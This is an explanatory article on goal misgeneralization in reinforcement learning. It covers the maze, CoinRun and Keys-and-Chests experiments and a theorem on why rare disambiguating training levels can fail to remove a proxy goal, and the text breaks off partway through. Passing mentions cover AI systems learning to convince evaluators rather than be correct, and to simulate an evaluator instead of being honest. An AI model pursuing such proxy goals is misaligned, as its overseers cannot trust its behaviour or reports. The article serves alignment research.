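# When rare disambiguating training episodes fail to stop an agent learning a proxy goal

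## Proxy goals, disambiguating levels and expected-return training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designer wants. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. An agent can earn high reward and still learn a different goal from the one its designer intended. Nobody notices as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour. When circumstances change and the goals call for different behaviour, the agent pursues the one it learned. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

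An obvious remedy is to add training situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, and to reward only the intended behaviour. This works with enough such situations, but agents trained with only a few have still learned the proxy goal, even though their training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The mouse earns a reward of 1 only for reaching a piece of cheese. Each episode ends when it reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that heads for the cheese. When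 the cheese is in the middle of the maze, the mouse that heads for the cheese still collects it, but the other goes to an empty corner.

A level is one generated situation, here a maze with a particular wall layout, starting square and cheese position. A policy gives the probability that the agent makes each possible move at every position in every level. Training changes the policy. The mouse's input marks every wall, its own square and the cheese, so if the mouse walks past the cheese, the cause cannot be missing information.

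The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives after t steps counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. For a policy π in a level θ (theta), the expected return is

V(π; θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over whatever chance enters into the moves and the environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set γ at 0.999. A mouse that reaches the cheese on its tenth move gets a return of 0.999⁹, about 0.991, and one that needs a hundred moves gets about 0.906. The best policy therefore takes a shortest path, though dawdling costs little compared with never arriving.

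The intended goal is the one rewarded in training, in this case reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that requires the same behaviour in most training levels but not in others, in this case reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the proxy precisely as a second reward function, which gives 1 the first time the mouse steps into the corner. They use this function only to classify levels and to measure what a trained agent does, not for training.

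### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same definition and add that the field still lacks a principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

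The word "goal" describes behaviour here. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. Calling the corner the mouse's goal therefore means that the mouse reliably gets there from different starting squares and with different wall layouts.

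The definition includes competence because many failures in new situations are plain breakdowns. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization. They also require that the agent still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. A mouse that had memorized a single route and bumped into walls whenever its starting square changed would not meet this requirement.

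A misspecified reward is a separate failure. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran there would receive full reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) separates the two failures by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high when the reward is misspecified and low when the agent misgeneralizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same two categories. Its example of a misspecified goal is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

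### CoinRun, where nothing told the goals apart

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

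The agent did sometimes collect the coin, so it may have been partly looking for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was mostly bumping into coins on its way. The original result is a little less clear. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

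The proxy goals "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training levels equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right".

Whatever the exact proxy, no training level in this demonstration separated it from the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues describe such training as underspecified, meaning that the goal the agent learns depends on the built-in biases of the network and the learning algorithm. The failure is troubling in practice but not very mysterious. The mouse's case is stranger because its cheese is only usually in the corner, and a few of its training mazes reward reaching the cheese but not the corner.

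### Ambiguous and disambiguating levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reason about those few mazes by classifying levels according to the return that proxy-optimal policies achieve under the intended goal. For a level θ, let P(θ) be the set of policies that achieve the highest possible return under the proxy goal. Let B(θ, C) be the set of policies whose return under the intended goal is within C of the best possible, where C ≥ 0. B(θ, 0) is therefore the set of policies that are optimal for the intended goal.

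- A level is ambiguous if P(θ) ⊆ B(θ, 0). Every best way of pursuing the proxy also earns the best possible reward. (Their own term is "non-distinguishing".)
- A level is C-disambiguating if P(θ) ⊄ B(θ, C). At least one best way of pursuing the proxy loses more than C. (Their term is "distinguishing".)

The phrase "at least one" means that a disambiguating level penalizes some policies that are optimal for the proxy but may barely penalize others. For example, a mouse that touches the corner first and then fetches the cheese is also optimal for the proxy, which rewards only the first visit to the corner, and it loses only a little of the cheese reward to discounting.

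Every level falls into one of the two classes when C = 0, but with a larger C some levels can fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some return but never more than C. These in-between levels hardly matter for the mouse, because a mouse that sits in the corner loses its whole return, which is at least 0.88 even if the cheese was 128 steps away.

Three mazes show how the classification works.

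In the first maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner and the mouse can reach it. The best policies for the proxy follow a shortest path to the corner, which is also a shortest path to the cheese. The maze is therefore ambiguous, and training on it will not discourage corner-seeking, however long the training lasts.

In the second maze, the cheese is in the middle, with open paths to both the cheese and the corner. One of the best policies for the proxy goal avoids the cheese, goes to the corner and stays there until time runs out. This policy earns no reward, so the maze is disambiguating.

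In the third maze, the cheese is again in the middle, but walls enclose it on every side. No policy can reach it, so every policy earns zero and is optimal for the intended goal, including those that go to the corner. The maze is therefore ambiguous, even though it looks like another disambiguating maze.

The third kind occurs because the maze generator puts a wall on each square with a probability of 25 per cent and does not check that a path to the cheese exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count every maze with the cheese away from the corner as disambiguating, which they acknowledge is approximate. The true share is slightly smaller than the nominal one because the cheese is walled off in some of these mazes.

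The proportion of training levels that are C-disambiguating is called α (alpha), and the rest are ambiguous. The corresponding proportion in deployment is β (beta), and the definition requires 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The CoinRun demonstration had α = 0. The worrying combination is an α close to zero with a β close to one, because the agent is then hardly ever tested in training on a difference it faces nearly all the time in deployment. In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent on mazes from a disambiguating generator and an ambiguous one, mixed in the proportion α to 1 − α, and test it only on mazes from the disambiguating generator.

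All this depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and concede that in practice designers may well get the reward wrong in such corner cases.

### Training on the average level

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. With a share α of disambiguating levels, the average splits into two parts:

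average return = (1 − α) × (average over ambiguous levels) + α × (average over disambiguating levels)

Training towards this objective is expected-return training, and its standard form is domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used that name for a robot vision technique that involved no reward. They trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, hoping that real images would resemble one more variation, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In reinforcement learning, the level is what gets randomized. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe sampling new environment parameters for each episode and training a policy to do well on average across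 them. They note that this does not guarantee good performance on any particular difficult configuration. For the mouse, domain randomization means that each round of learning uses a new batch of mazes from the same mixture, regardless of how well the mouse is doing on either kind.

Both the mouse and the original CoinRun agent are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly, using the agent's own experience to estimate which direction will raise the return. The current policy first plays through a batch of levels. For each move, the algorithm then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than predicted from that position. It changes the network's parameters to make moves with a positive advantage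 more probable and moves with a negative advantage less probable. PPO goes over each batch several times, and it removes the incentive to push a move's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, for instance 20 per cent either way. A mouse that happens to find cheese in an odd place thus becomes somewhat more likely to repeat the moves that took it there.

### Why a perfect optimizer would go for the cheese

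The mouse does not have to do worse in the rare mazes to do well in the common ones, even though it is trained on average return. The policy takes the level as part of its input, so it can behave one way when the cheese is in the corner and another way when it is not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general by taking an optimal policy for each level and combining them into a single policy that follows the one for the current level. The combined policy is optimal in every level. In the mouse's case, "go to the cheese" is optimal in every maze, including the ambiguous ones.

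A policy with the highest possible average return must therefore be optimal in every level that has any chance of coming up in training. If it were suboptimal in one of them, the combined policy would have a higher average return, though the difference might be tiny. A mouse that sits in the corner loses more than C in each disambiguating maze, so it loses more than αC on average, which is positive for any α above zero.

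The argument depends on which disambiguating levels training can produce. If the stray cheese only appeared one square from the corner, even a perfect optimizer could ignore cheese anywhere else. But the generator for the mouse's rare disambiguating mazes can place the cheese on any open square, and it also makes the test mazes. A perfect optimizer would therefore go for the cheese at test time whether disambiguating mazes made up half of its training or one maze in a hundred thousand. Agents trained by domain randomization with a small but positive α have still gone to the corner, so we need to explain why they don't learn what a perfect optimizer would.

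## Experiments in which the proxy survived rare disambiguating levels

The CoinRun agent never met a training level that separated the coin from the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents that did meet disambiguating levels, but rarely. In three small worlds, they used domain randomization on mixtures whose share of disambiguating levels, α, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. For comparison, they also trained agents on no disambiguating levels (α = 0) and on only disambiguating levels (α = 1). In two of the worlds, agents still learned the proxy when one training level in a hundred rewarded only the intended goal.

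### The three worlds

All three worlds share the size, scattered walls and time limit of the cheese maze already described, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call Cheese in the Corner.

Cheese on a Dish adds a second object. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish. In the ambiguous mazes the cheese lies on the dish, so the two goals coincide. In the disambiguating mazes the generator places them independently. The dish moves from maze to maze, so the mouse has to look for an object rather than learn one location. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer get the cheese. Pursuing the proxy therefore loses more reward than in Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that visits the corner can still turn round and fetch the cheese.

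The idea comes from an earlier maze experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The two candidate goals in that experiment were the colour and shape of a single object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use two objects, and bias the mouse towards the dish by marking it on six layers of the input and the cheese on only one.

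In Keys and Chests, the mouse picks up keys by walking over them and spends one key on each chest it opens. It earns a reward of 1 for each chest and nothing for keys. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake as well as open chests. The ambiguous mazes contain 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that collects every key behaves almost correctly. The disambiguating mazes contain 10 keys and 3 chests, so seven of the keys are useless. In both kinds of maze, the episode ends early if the mouse opens three chests.

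Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

The distinction between ambiguous and disambiguating levels fits Keys and Chests only loosely. With γ at 0.999, a mouse that opens its three chests on steps 10, 20 and 30 gets a return of about 2.94. If it tours the maze for keys first and opens the chests on steps 60, 70 and 80, it gets about 2.80. Even if it opens all three in the last few steps before time runs out, it loses about 0.36 out of a possible 3. Collecting keys therefore reduces the return substantially only when the mouse runs out of time with chests still closed. In some layouts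 the surplus keys lie on the way to the chests, so collecting them doesn't reduce the return at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly describe their classification of these mazes as approximate.

### Training and testing the mice

The mouse's input is a stack of 15-by-15 grids of yes-or-no values covering the maze and the wall around it. Separate grids mark the walls, the mouse and each kind of object, and in Keys and Chests another grid marks the keys the mouse is carrying. The policy is a convolutional network, a type developed for processing images. Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted it from a game-playing system called IMPALA and, like Langosco and colleagues, left out its memory component, which the mouse doesn't need because it sees the whole maze at every step.

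In each round of PPO, 256 copies of the mouse play for 128 steps each, and the algorithm then trains on this experience five times. Training lasts 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

These settings give a rough idea of how much evidence against the proxy the mouse receives. If every copy starts each round in a fresh maze, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million mazes. At the lowest α, only about 16 of them are disambiguating, too few to expect the mouse to learn much from. At α = 0.001 there are about 1,600, and at α = 0.01 about 16,000. Failures near the top of this range are the interesting ones, because the mouse has had a good deal of practice in mazes that reward only the intended goal.

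Abdel Sadek and colleagues test each trained mouse on 256 disambiguating mazes for 512 steps each, which is enough for at least four episodes per maze. They score each mouse by its average return on the intended goal, then average the scores over the separately trained mice for each setting: eight in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests.

In Cheese in the Corner, walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese in about 7 per cent of the disambiguating mazes, so no policy can average more than about 0.93 on this test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use the mice trained with α = 1 as the practical reference for a good score.

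A mouse that seeks only the corner would still score above zero, because it collects any cheese it steps on. The shortest path to the corner covers about a dozen of the roughly 127 open squares, so this mouse would run over the cheese in about one maze in ten. A low positive score therefore doesn't show that a mouse is seeking cheese.

### Where the proxy gave way

In all three worlds, mice trained with a small enough α scored poorly on the disambiguating mazes, while those trained with a larger α scored well. The share α at which scores improved differed between worlds.

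| World | Proxy goal | Length of training | Mice per setting | Approximate α needed to avoid the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | 200 million steps | 8 | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | 200 million steps | 3 | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 400 million steps | 5 | 10% |

The experiments span four orders of magnitude, so they locate the thresholds only coarsely. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse still failed with 1 per cent disambiguating levels but had largely recovered at around 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, it still failed at 0.1 per cent after 200 million steps, although longer runs gradually corrected this.

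A perfect optimizer would learn the intended goal at any positive α, but the outcome of actual training depends heavily on α, the share of disambiguating levels. Network size and the strength of PPO cannot explain the failures at low α, because the same network and algorithm produced a cheese-seeker when α was large. Training methods that find the mazes where the mouse does badly and repeat them also succeeded in Cheese in the Corner when α was 1 per cent.

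The experiments do not support the conclusion that a location makes a more persistent proxy than an object. Cheese on a Dish differs from Cheese in the Corner in what the proxy is, how prominently the input marks it, and whether the mouse can still get the cheese after pursuing the proxy. The score for each Cheese on a Dish setting is also an average over only three mice. Any of these could have moved the threshold, so the 1 per cent and 10 per cent figures are best treated as specific to these two set-ups.

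### Was the mouse lost, or was it going somewhere else?

The mouse could also score low on the disambiguating mazes because it was bad at solving them, which would not be goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore ran two further checks.

They first measured the return on ambiguous mazes. In both cheese worlds it was high for every α, so all of these mice could find their way through new mazes to a target. In Keys and Chests it was high for every α except 1. The mice with α = 1 had trained only with plentiful keys and few chests, and they did worse when keys became scarce.

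They then measured the mice's return on the proxy goal in the disambiguating mazes. In Cheese on a Dish, for instance, a mouse gets a proxy return of 1 for collecting the dish. The proxy return was high where the return on the intended goal was low, and it fell as the intended return rose with α. The mice that missed the cheese were therefore reaching the corner or the dish.

This is good evidence for the two cheese worlds, because a mouse that wandered aimlessly would sometimes hit the corner within 128 steps, but not reliably. In Cheese in the Corner, a proxy return can also be lower than a reader might expect and still count as high, because the corner is often out of reach. The generator puts a wall on the corner square in a quarter of the disambiguating mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the mouse can't reach the corner in about 18 per cent of mazes even when that square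 is open. These figures imply that a mouse that always headed for the corner could reach it in only about 60 per cent of the test mazes.

The check is weaker in Keys and Chests, which has no equally clean proxy return. The reported measure is instead the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. At most three chests are within reach in these mazes, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has collected some it cannot use. But the mouse picks up keys just by walking over them, and each maze has ten, so a mouse that was seeking chests but was slow to find them would also accumulate keys. This is a real possibility because the mouse trained mostly in mazes with ten chests, where one was nearly always close by. The high key counts are consistent with key-seeking, but they may also partly reflect difficulty finding rare chests.

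### A mouse can follow the proxy in some places only

So far the mouse has appeared to seek either the cheese or the corner, but we can't confirm this from an average score. Suppose the mice trained at some α collect the cheese in half the test mazes. Half of the mice may have learned the intended goal and the rest not, or every mouse may hesitate between the two goals wherever the cheese is. Each mouse could also reliably go for the cheese in some positions and ignore it in others.

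Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped the behaviour of individual mice in Cheese in the Corner. They fixed the wall layout and the mouse's starting square, then placed the cheese on each of the other 122 open squares in turn and ran the mouse for 512 steps per placement. They coloured each square by the mouse's average return when the cheese was there, producing one heatmap for each combination of α and training method.

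The maps show that as α increased, the mouse collected the cheese from a growing proportion of the squares, rather than switching from failing everywhere to succeeding everywhere. Some mice also did badly at certain cheese positions even though they coped with others. Since each map describes a single mouse, the partial success cannot come only from averaging good mice with bad ones.

A mouse that fetches the cheese from one part of the maze but ignores it in another is not well described as wanting either the cheese or the corner. It evidently learned something from the rare mazes, but what it learned did not extend to every position. A mouse with a good average score can therefore still fail at particular positions, which matters if those positions are common in deployment.

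The heatmap for each setting covers only one mouse, the first of the eight, in one layout of walls, so the exact location of a blind spot may be specific to that mouse or maze. The colours show missed cheese, but not where the mouse went instead. When α is low, the proxy returns suggest that it most likely went to the corner. If an otherwise competent mouse has an isolated blind spot, it may just as plausibly have got stuck.

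### CoinRun with 2 per cent random coins

An earlier result looks more encouraging. After their CoinRun demonstration, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in zero to 20 per cent of the training levels, depending on the agent. They then tested each agent in levels where the coin was always placed randomly and counted how often it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level.

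"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reported that goal generalization was "greatly improved" when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, and that more randomization helped further. Some failures must therefore have remained at 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later summarized the result as showing that 2 per cent prevents goal misgeneralization, which is stronger than the original wording.

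*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gave an earlier account of the same experiment, with a chart of the results. In a comment below it, adamShimi roughly estimated that 2 per cent of random coins cut the frequency of the failure to a third. This is one person's reading of the 2021 chart and therefore weak evidence, but it fits "greatly improved" better than "prevents".

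The same reader noticed that capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more frequent as randomly placed coins became more common. Langosco and colleagues measured these failures separately, in the training levels, where the coin was usually still at the end. The reader guessed that a moderate number of randomly placed coins teaches the agent that running right is not the whole task, without giving it enough practice to become competent at the harder task. Nobody in the discussion tested this. If the guess is correct, the agent gets worse at the game for a period while the proxy is being removed.

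The CoinRun result is consistent with the maze results. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse failed when 1 per cent of training levels were disambiguating and succeeded at around 10 per cent, so a large but incomplete improvement at 2 per cent would fit that pattern. The two experiments also use different measures, missed coins in CoinRun and average return in Cheese in the Corner.

The CoinRun and maze experiments also trained their agents differently. The CoinRun agents learned from the game's pixels, while the maze agents learned from grids that mark each object separately. The CoinRun agents trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so a 2 per cent share meant about 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins, which an agent could meet repeatedly. The maze experiments drew new levels throughout. Langosco and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the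 network, ten times as high as in the mazes. Any of these differences might make a few disambiguating levels more or less effective, but neither experiment varied them to test this.

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of levels with randomly placed coins between zero and 2 per cent, so their experiment doesn't show whether CoinRun has a threshold like the one found in the mazes. The true share of disambiguating levels was also slightly below 2 per cent, because some randomly placed coins lie on the route of an agent that simply runs right.

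In a separate maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. So in two sets of experiments, agents kept a proxy that training sometimes penalized. The two sets are not wholly independent, since David Krueger is an author of both papers. Both sets used PPO agents in small game worlds, and neither tested language models.

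## First explanation: a nearly optimal policy can afford to fail on rare levels

Perfect training would produce a policy that fetches the cheese at any positive α, but real training stops short of the optimum. If disambiguating levels are rare enough, a proxy-seeking policy that fails in every one of them still earns almost the highest possible average return, so training can end with that policy.

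Several features of the maze experiments keep the mice from becoming perfect. Training lasts a fixed number of steps, whatever the mouse has learned by then. PPO adds a small bonus for keeping the mouse's moves unpredictable, which encourages exploration but means that training does not aim purely at return. The learning rate also stays constant to the end, so the network keeps shifting with each new batch of experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model such causes one by one. They reason that training has finite optimization power, and they treat its result as an arbitrary policy that satisfies

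average training return ≥ best possible average training return − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small threshold. A policy that meets this condition counts as approximately optimal.

### The corner-seeker and the dawdler

Suppose that 1 per cent of training mazes and all deployment mazes are disambiguating. One mouse always takes a shortest path to the cheese and earns 0.98 in both kinds of maze, the return for arriving on the 21st move. Another always heads for the corner, so it earns 0.98 when the cheese is there and nothing otherwise. A third always fetches the cheese but wastes ten steps on the way.

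| Policy | Return in ambiguous mazes | Return in disambiguating mazes | Average in training (α = 1%) | Average in deployment (β = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the cheese | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Straight to the corner | 0.980 | 0 | 0.970 | 0 |
| To the cheese, ten steps late | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The corner-seeker loses about 0.01 in training and 0.98 in deployment. Its training average matches the dawdler's to three decimal places, so both policies count as nearly optimal when ε is 0.01, even though the dawdler is harmless and the corner-seeker fails completely in deployment.

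A developer watching the training score would struggle to notice a gap of 0.01. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of ambiguous mazes, but this share varies by chance from batch to batch. In a batch of 256 mazes, this variation alone typically moves the average return by about 0.02.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes the example. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are C-disambiguating, and that the rest are ambiguous. If α ≤ ε, they prove, there is a policy that

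- falls short of the best average return in training by at most ε,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls short of the best average return in deployment by more than βC.

They construct the policy one level at a time. In each disambiguating level, they pick a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C of the intended return. Such a behaviour exists by the definition of a disambiguating level. In each ambiguous level, they pick any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. A single policy can combine all these choices, as in the argument about the perfect optimizer.

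The next step is to bound the loss in training, meaning the shortfall from the best possible average. In ambiguous levels the loss is zero by definition. Let L be the policy's mean loss in the disambiguating training levels. L cannot exceed 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

loss in training = (1 − α) × 0 + α × L ≤ α ≤ ε

and the policy counts as approximately optimal.

In deployment, the policy again loses nothing in ambiguous levels, but it loses more than C in every disambiguating one. These make up a share β of the total, so

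loss in deployment > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC

which completes the proof. In the example, the corner-seeker loses 0.98 in each disambiguating maze, so C can be any number below 0.98. With β at 100 per cent, the theorem then guarantees a loss of practically the whole return.

When walls block the way to the corner, the policy in the proof avoids the cheese. The proof can use such a policy because no policy can earn the proxy reward in that maze, so all of them are equally good at pursuing the proxy. A real corner-seeking mouse would have no reason to avoid the cheese and might well come across it while looking for a way through, in which case its loss would be smaller.

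### The loss matters as well as the share

The condition α ≤ ε is stricter than it needs to be, because it allows for the possibility that the policy loses its whole return in every disambiguating level. The proof gives the actual training loss as αL. A proxy policy that loses nothing in ambiguous levels is therefore approximately optimal exactly when

α × L ≤ ε

This makes a large difference when pursuing the proxy reduces the return only slightly. The Keys and Chests mouse that opens its three chests only just before time runs out loses about 0.12 of the maximum return. With an ε of 0.01, the theorem's condition covers this mouse only up to an α of 1 per cent. If the mouse loses nothing in the ambiguous mazes, the sharper condition covers it up to about 8 per cent.

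The sharper condition also applies to mice that fail in only some places. With an ε of 0.01, a mouse could miss the cheese in every disambiguating maze when α is 1 per cent, in about half of them when α is 2 per cent, and in about a tenth when α is 10 per cent. This fits the heatmaps in Cheese in the Corner, in which the mouse collected the cheese from more squares as α rose. The condition also allows failures on isolated squares when α is fairly high. It does not determine which squares the mouse will neglect.

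For any fixed ε, the proxy policy therefore counts as nearly optimal when α is small enough, though for a fixed positive α it no longer does once ε is below αC. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) contains similar results about reward models, which are programs that learn from data how to score an agent's behaviour. If a reward model's average error is low enough, training on its scores cannot produce a policy with a large worst-case loss. But for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions still allow such a policy. In both settings, the average can look good because the cases that would worsen it are rare in the data.

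### A possible outcome is not a predicted one

Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can be approximately optimal, but not that training will find it. The policies within ε of the optimum also include the ideal cheese-seeker, the dawdler, and many mixtures, such as a mouse that ignores the cheese only in the bottom row. The theorem gives no reason to expect the corner-seeker rather than one of these.

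Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias", which is the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some policies rather than others that earn similar rewards. They therefore present their experiments as consistent with Theorem 1, and do not claim that the theorem predicted the point at which agents would stop learning the proxy goal.

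*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, with the same limitation, that an agent may misgeneralize if its training environment is ambiguous between two goals. The paper applies this result to honesty. An AI system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. In that case, as in the original CoinRun experiment, pursuing the wrong goal loses no reward in training. Theorem 1 shows that misgeneralization is also possible when pursuing the wrong goal loses a little reward.

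That extension is still useful because, with a tolerance of ε, inductive bias can select among many more policies, including some that do slightly worse in training and far worse in deployment. If inductive bias could only break ties between policies with the highest possible return, any positive α would rule out corner-seeking, because its return would no longer be the highest. Tolerance can therefore explain why the proxy was still available to be learned, but something else has to explain why the mouse learned it.

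Brown and Young studied that remaining question empirically. They trained agents with more than 100 training pipelines and tested each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to find out how well they could predict an agent's behaviour from its pipeline. Theorem 1 does not predict this behaviour for any particular pipeline.

### How large would ε have to be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not measure ε, but we can infer a lower limit on it from their failed mice. In Cheese in the Corner, the best possible average in the disambiguating mazes is about 0.92, allowing for walled-off cheese and path length. A corner-seeking mouse gets about 0.1 by accident, so its mean loss in those mazes is roughly 0.8.

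The mice still followed the proxy when α was 1 per cent, so ε must have been at least 0.008. They had largely stopped following it by the time α reached about 10 per cent. If they followed it until just below that point, ε must have been close to 0.08. The recovery at 10 per cent doesn't set an upper limit on ε, because training can find a good policy even when a bad one would also be close enough to the optimum.

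An ε of 0.008 is easy to believe, because a mouse would have that average loss in ambiguous mazes if it wasted about ten steps in each one it could solve. A value of 0.08 is much harder to believe. Wasted steps could hardly cause a loss that large before time ran out, so the mouse would have to miss the cheese altogether in about one in ten of the solvable ambiguous mazes.

The same mice did not seem to fail that often, since their return on ambiguous mazes was high at every α. They could still have wasted ten steps, however, because the test recorded only their return, not how far it fell short of the best possible return. A single tolerance for all levels is therefore plausible when α is 1 per cent or less, but becomes harder to believe as α approaches 10 per cent.

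Good performance in ambiguous mazes is consistent with Theorem 1, since the policy in the proof loses nothing there, but it is evidence against the idea that training ends at an arbitrary policy within ε of the optimum. Ambiguous mazes made up at least 90 per cent of training in all the mixtures tested, so an arbitrary policy with a loss of 0.08 could easily have failed in some of them. The mice failed mostly in the disambiguating mazes, which a uniform tolerance does not explain.

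The two cheese worlds raise a further difficulty. An agent that ignores the cheese loses at least as much in Cheese on a Dish as in Cheese in the Corner, yet the proxy survived training with 1 per cent disambiguating levels only in Cheese in the Corner. Either ε differed between the worlds or something other than the size of the loss affected the result, but the evidence is weak because the thresholds are so coarse.

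### Inferring ε from the failure it should explain

These estimates of ε all come from the failures they are meant to explain, so the explanation is circular. The proxy supposedly survived at an α of 1 per cent because ε was at least 0.008, but the only evidence for that value is that the proxy survived. If it had survived at 20 per cent, the same reasoning would have given an ε of at least 0.16.

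PPO has no setting that corresponds to ε, and it doesn't stop learning when the average return is high enough. It still reinforces a chance success in a disambiguating maze, no matter how well the mouse does in the other 99 per cent of mazes. So ε describes how far from the optimum the policy was when training ended, and a full explanation would also have to identify why it got no closer.

An independent measurement would remove the circularity, and one is possible in the maze worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already calculate the best possible return for each maze from the length of the shortest path, to find mazes where the mouse does badly. The same calculation could show how far mice trained only on ambiguous mazes fall short of the optimum. Dividing that shortfall by 0.8 would predict the largest α at which corner-seeking could survive. For instance, a shortfall of 0.004 would predict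 a limit of 0.5 per cent, and the proxy's survival at 1 per cent would then be evidence against a uniform tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not make this comparison.

A defender of the explanation can reply that ε was never meant to be spread evenly across levels. Finite optimization power covers every limit on training, including the shortage of practice in rare levels and the fact that some goals are easier to learn than others. Training would come closer to the optimum in mazes the mouse sees constantly than in those it hardly ever sees, and ε would be the total shortfall. This is a fair reading of the theorem, which places no condition on how the loss is distributed. But it makes tolerance compatible with almost any result, and the other two explanations are still needed to account for why the losses fall where they do.

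Tolerance still has testable consequences on this broader reading. Longer training should reduce ε, and anything that reduces ε should leave less room for the proxy. Changing the training objective could also help, because average return multiplies the loss in disambiguating levels by α. Training could instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum on this objective loses at most ε in deployment, however rare the disambiguating levels were in training.

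## Second explanation: rare levels give too little learning signal

Tolerance explains how a corner-seeking mouse can score well in training, but not why it loses reward in the disambiguating mazes rather than the others. An obvious answer is that the mouse learns less from the disambiguating mazes because it practises in them less often. If so, it would have learned to seek the cheese if those mazes had provided enough learning signal.

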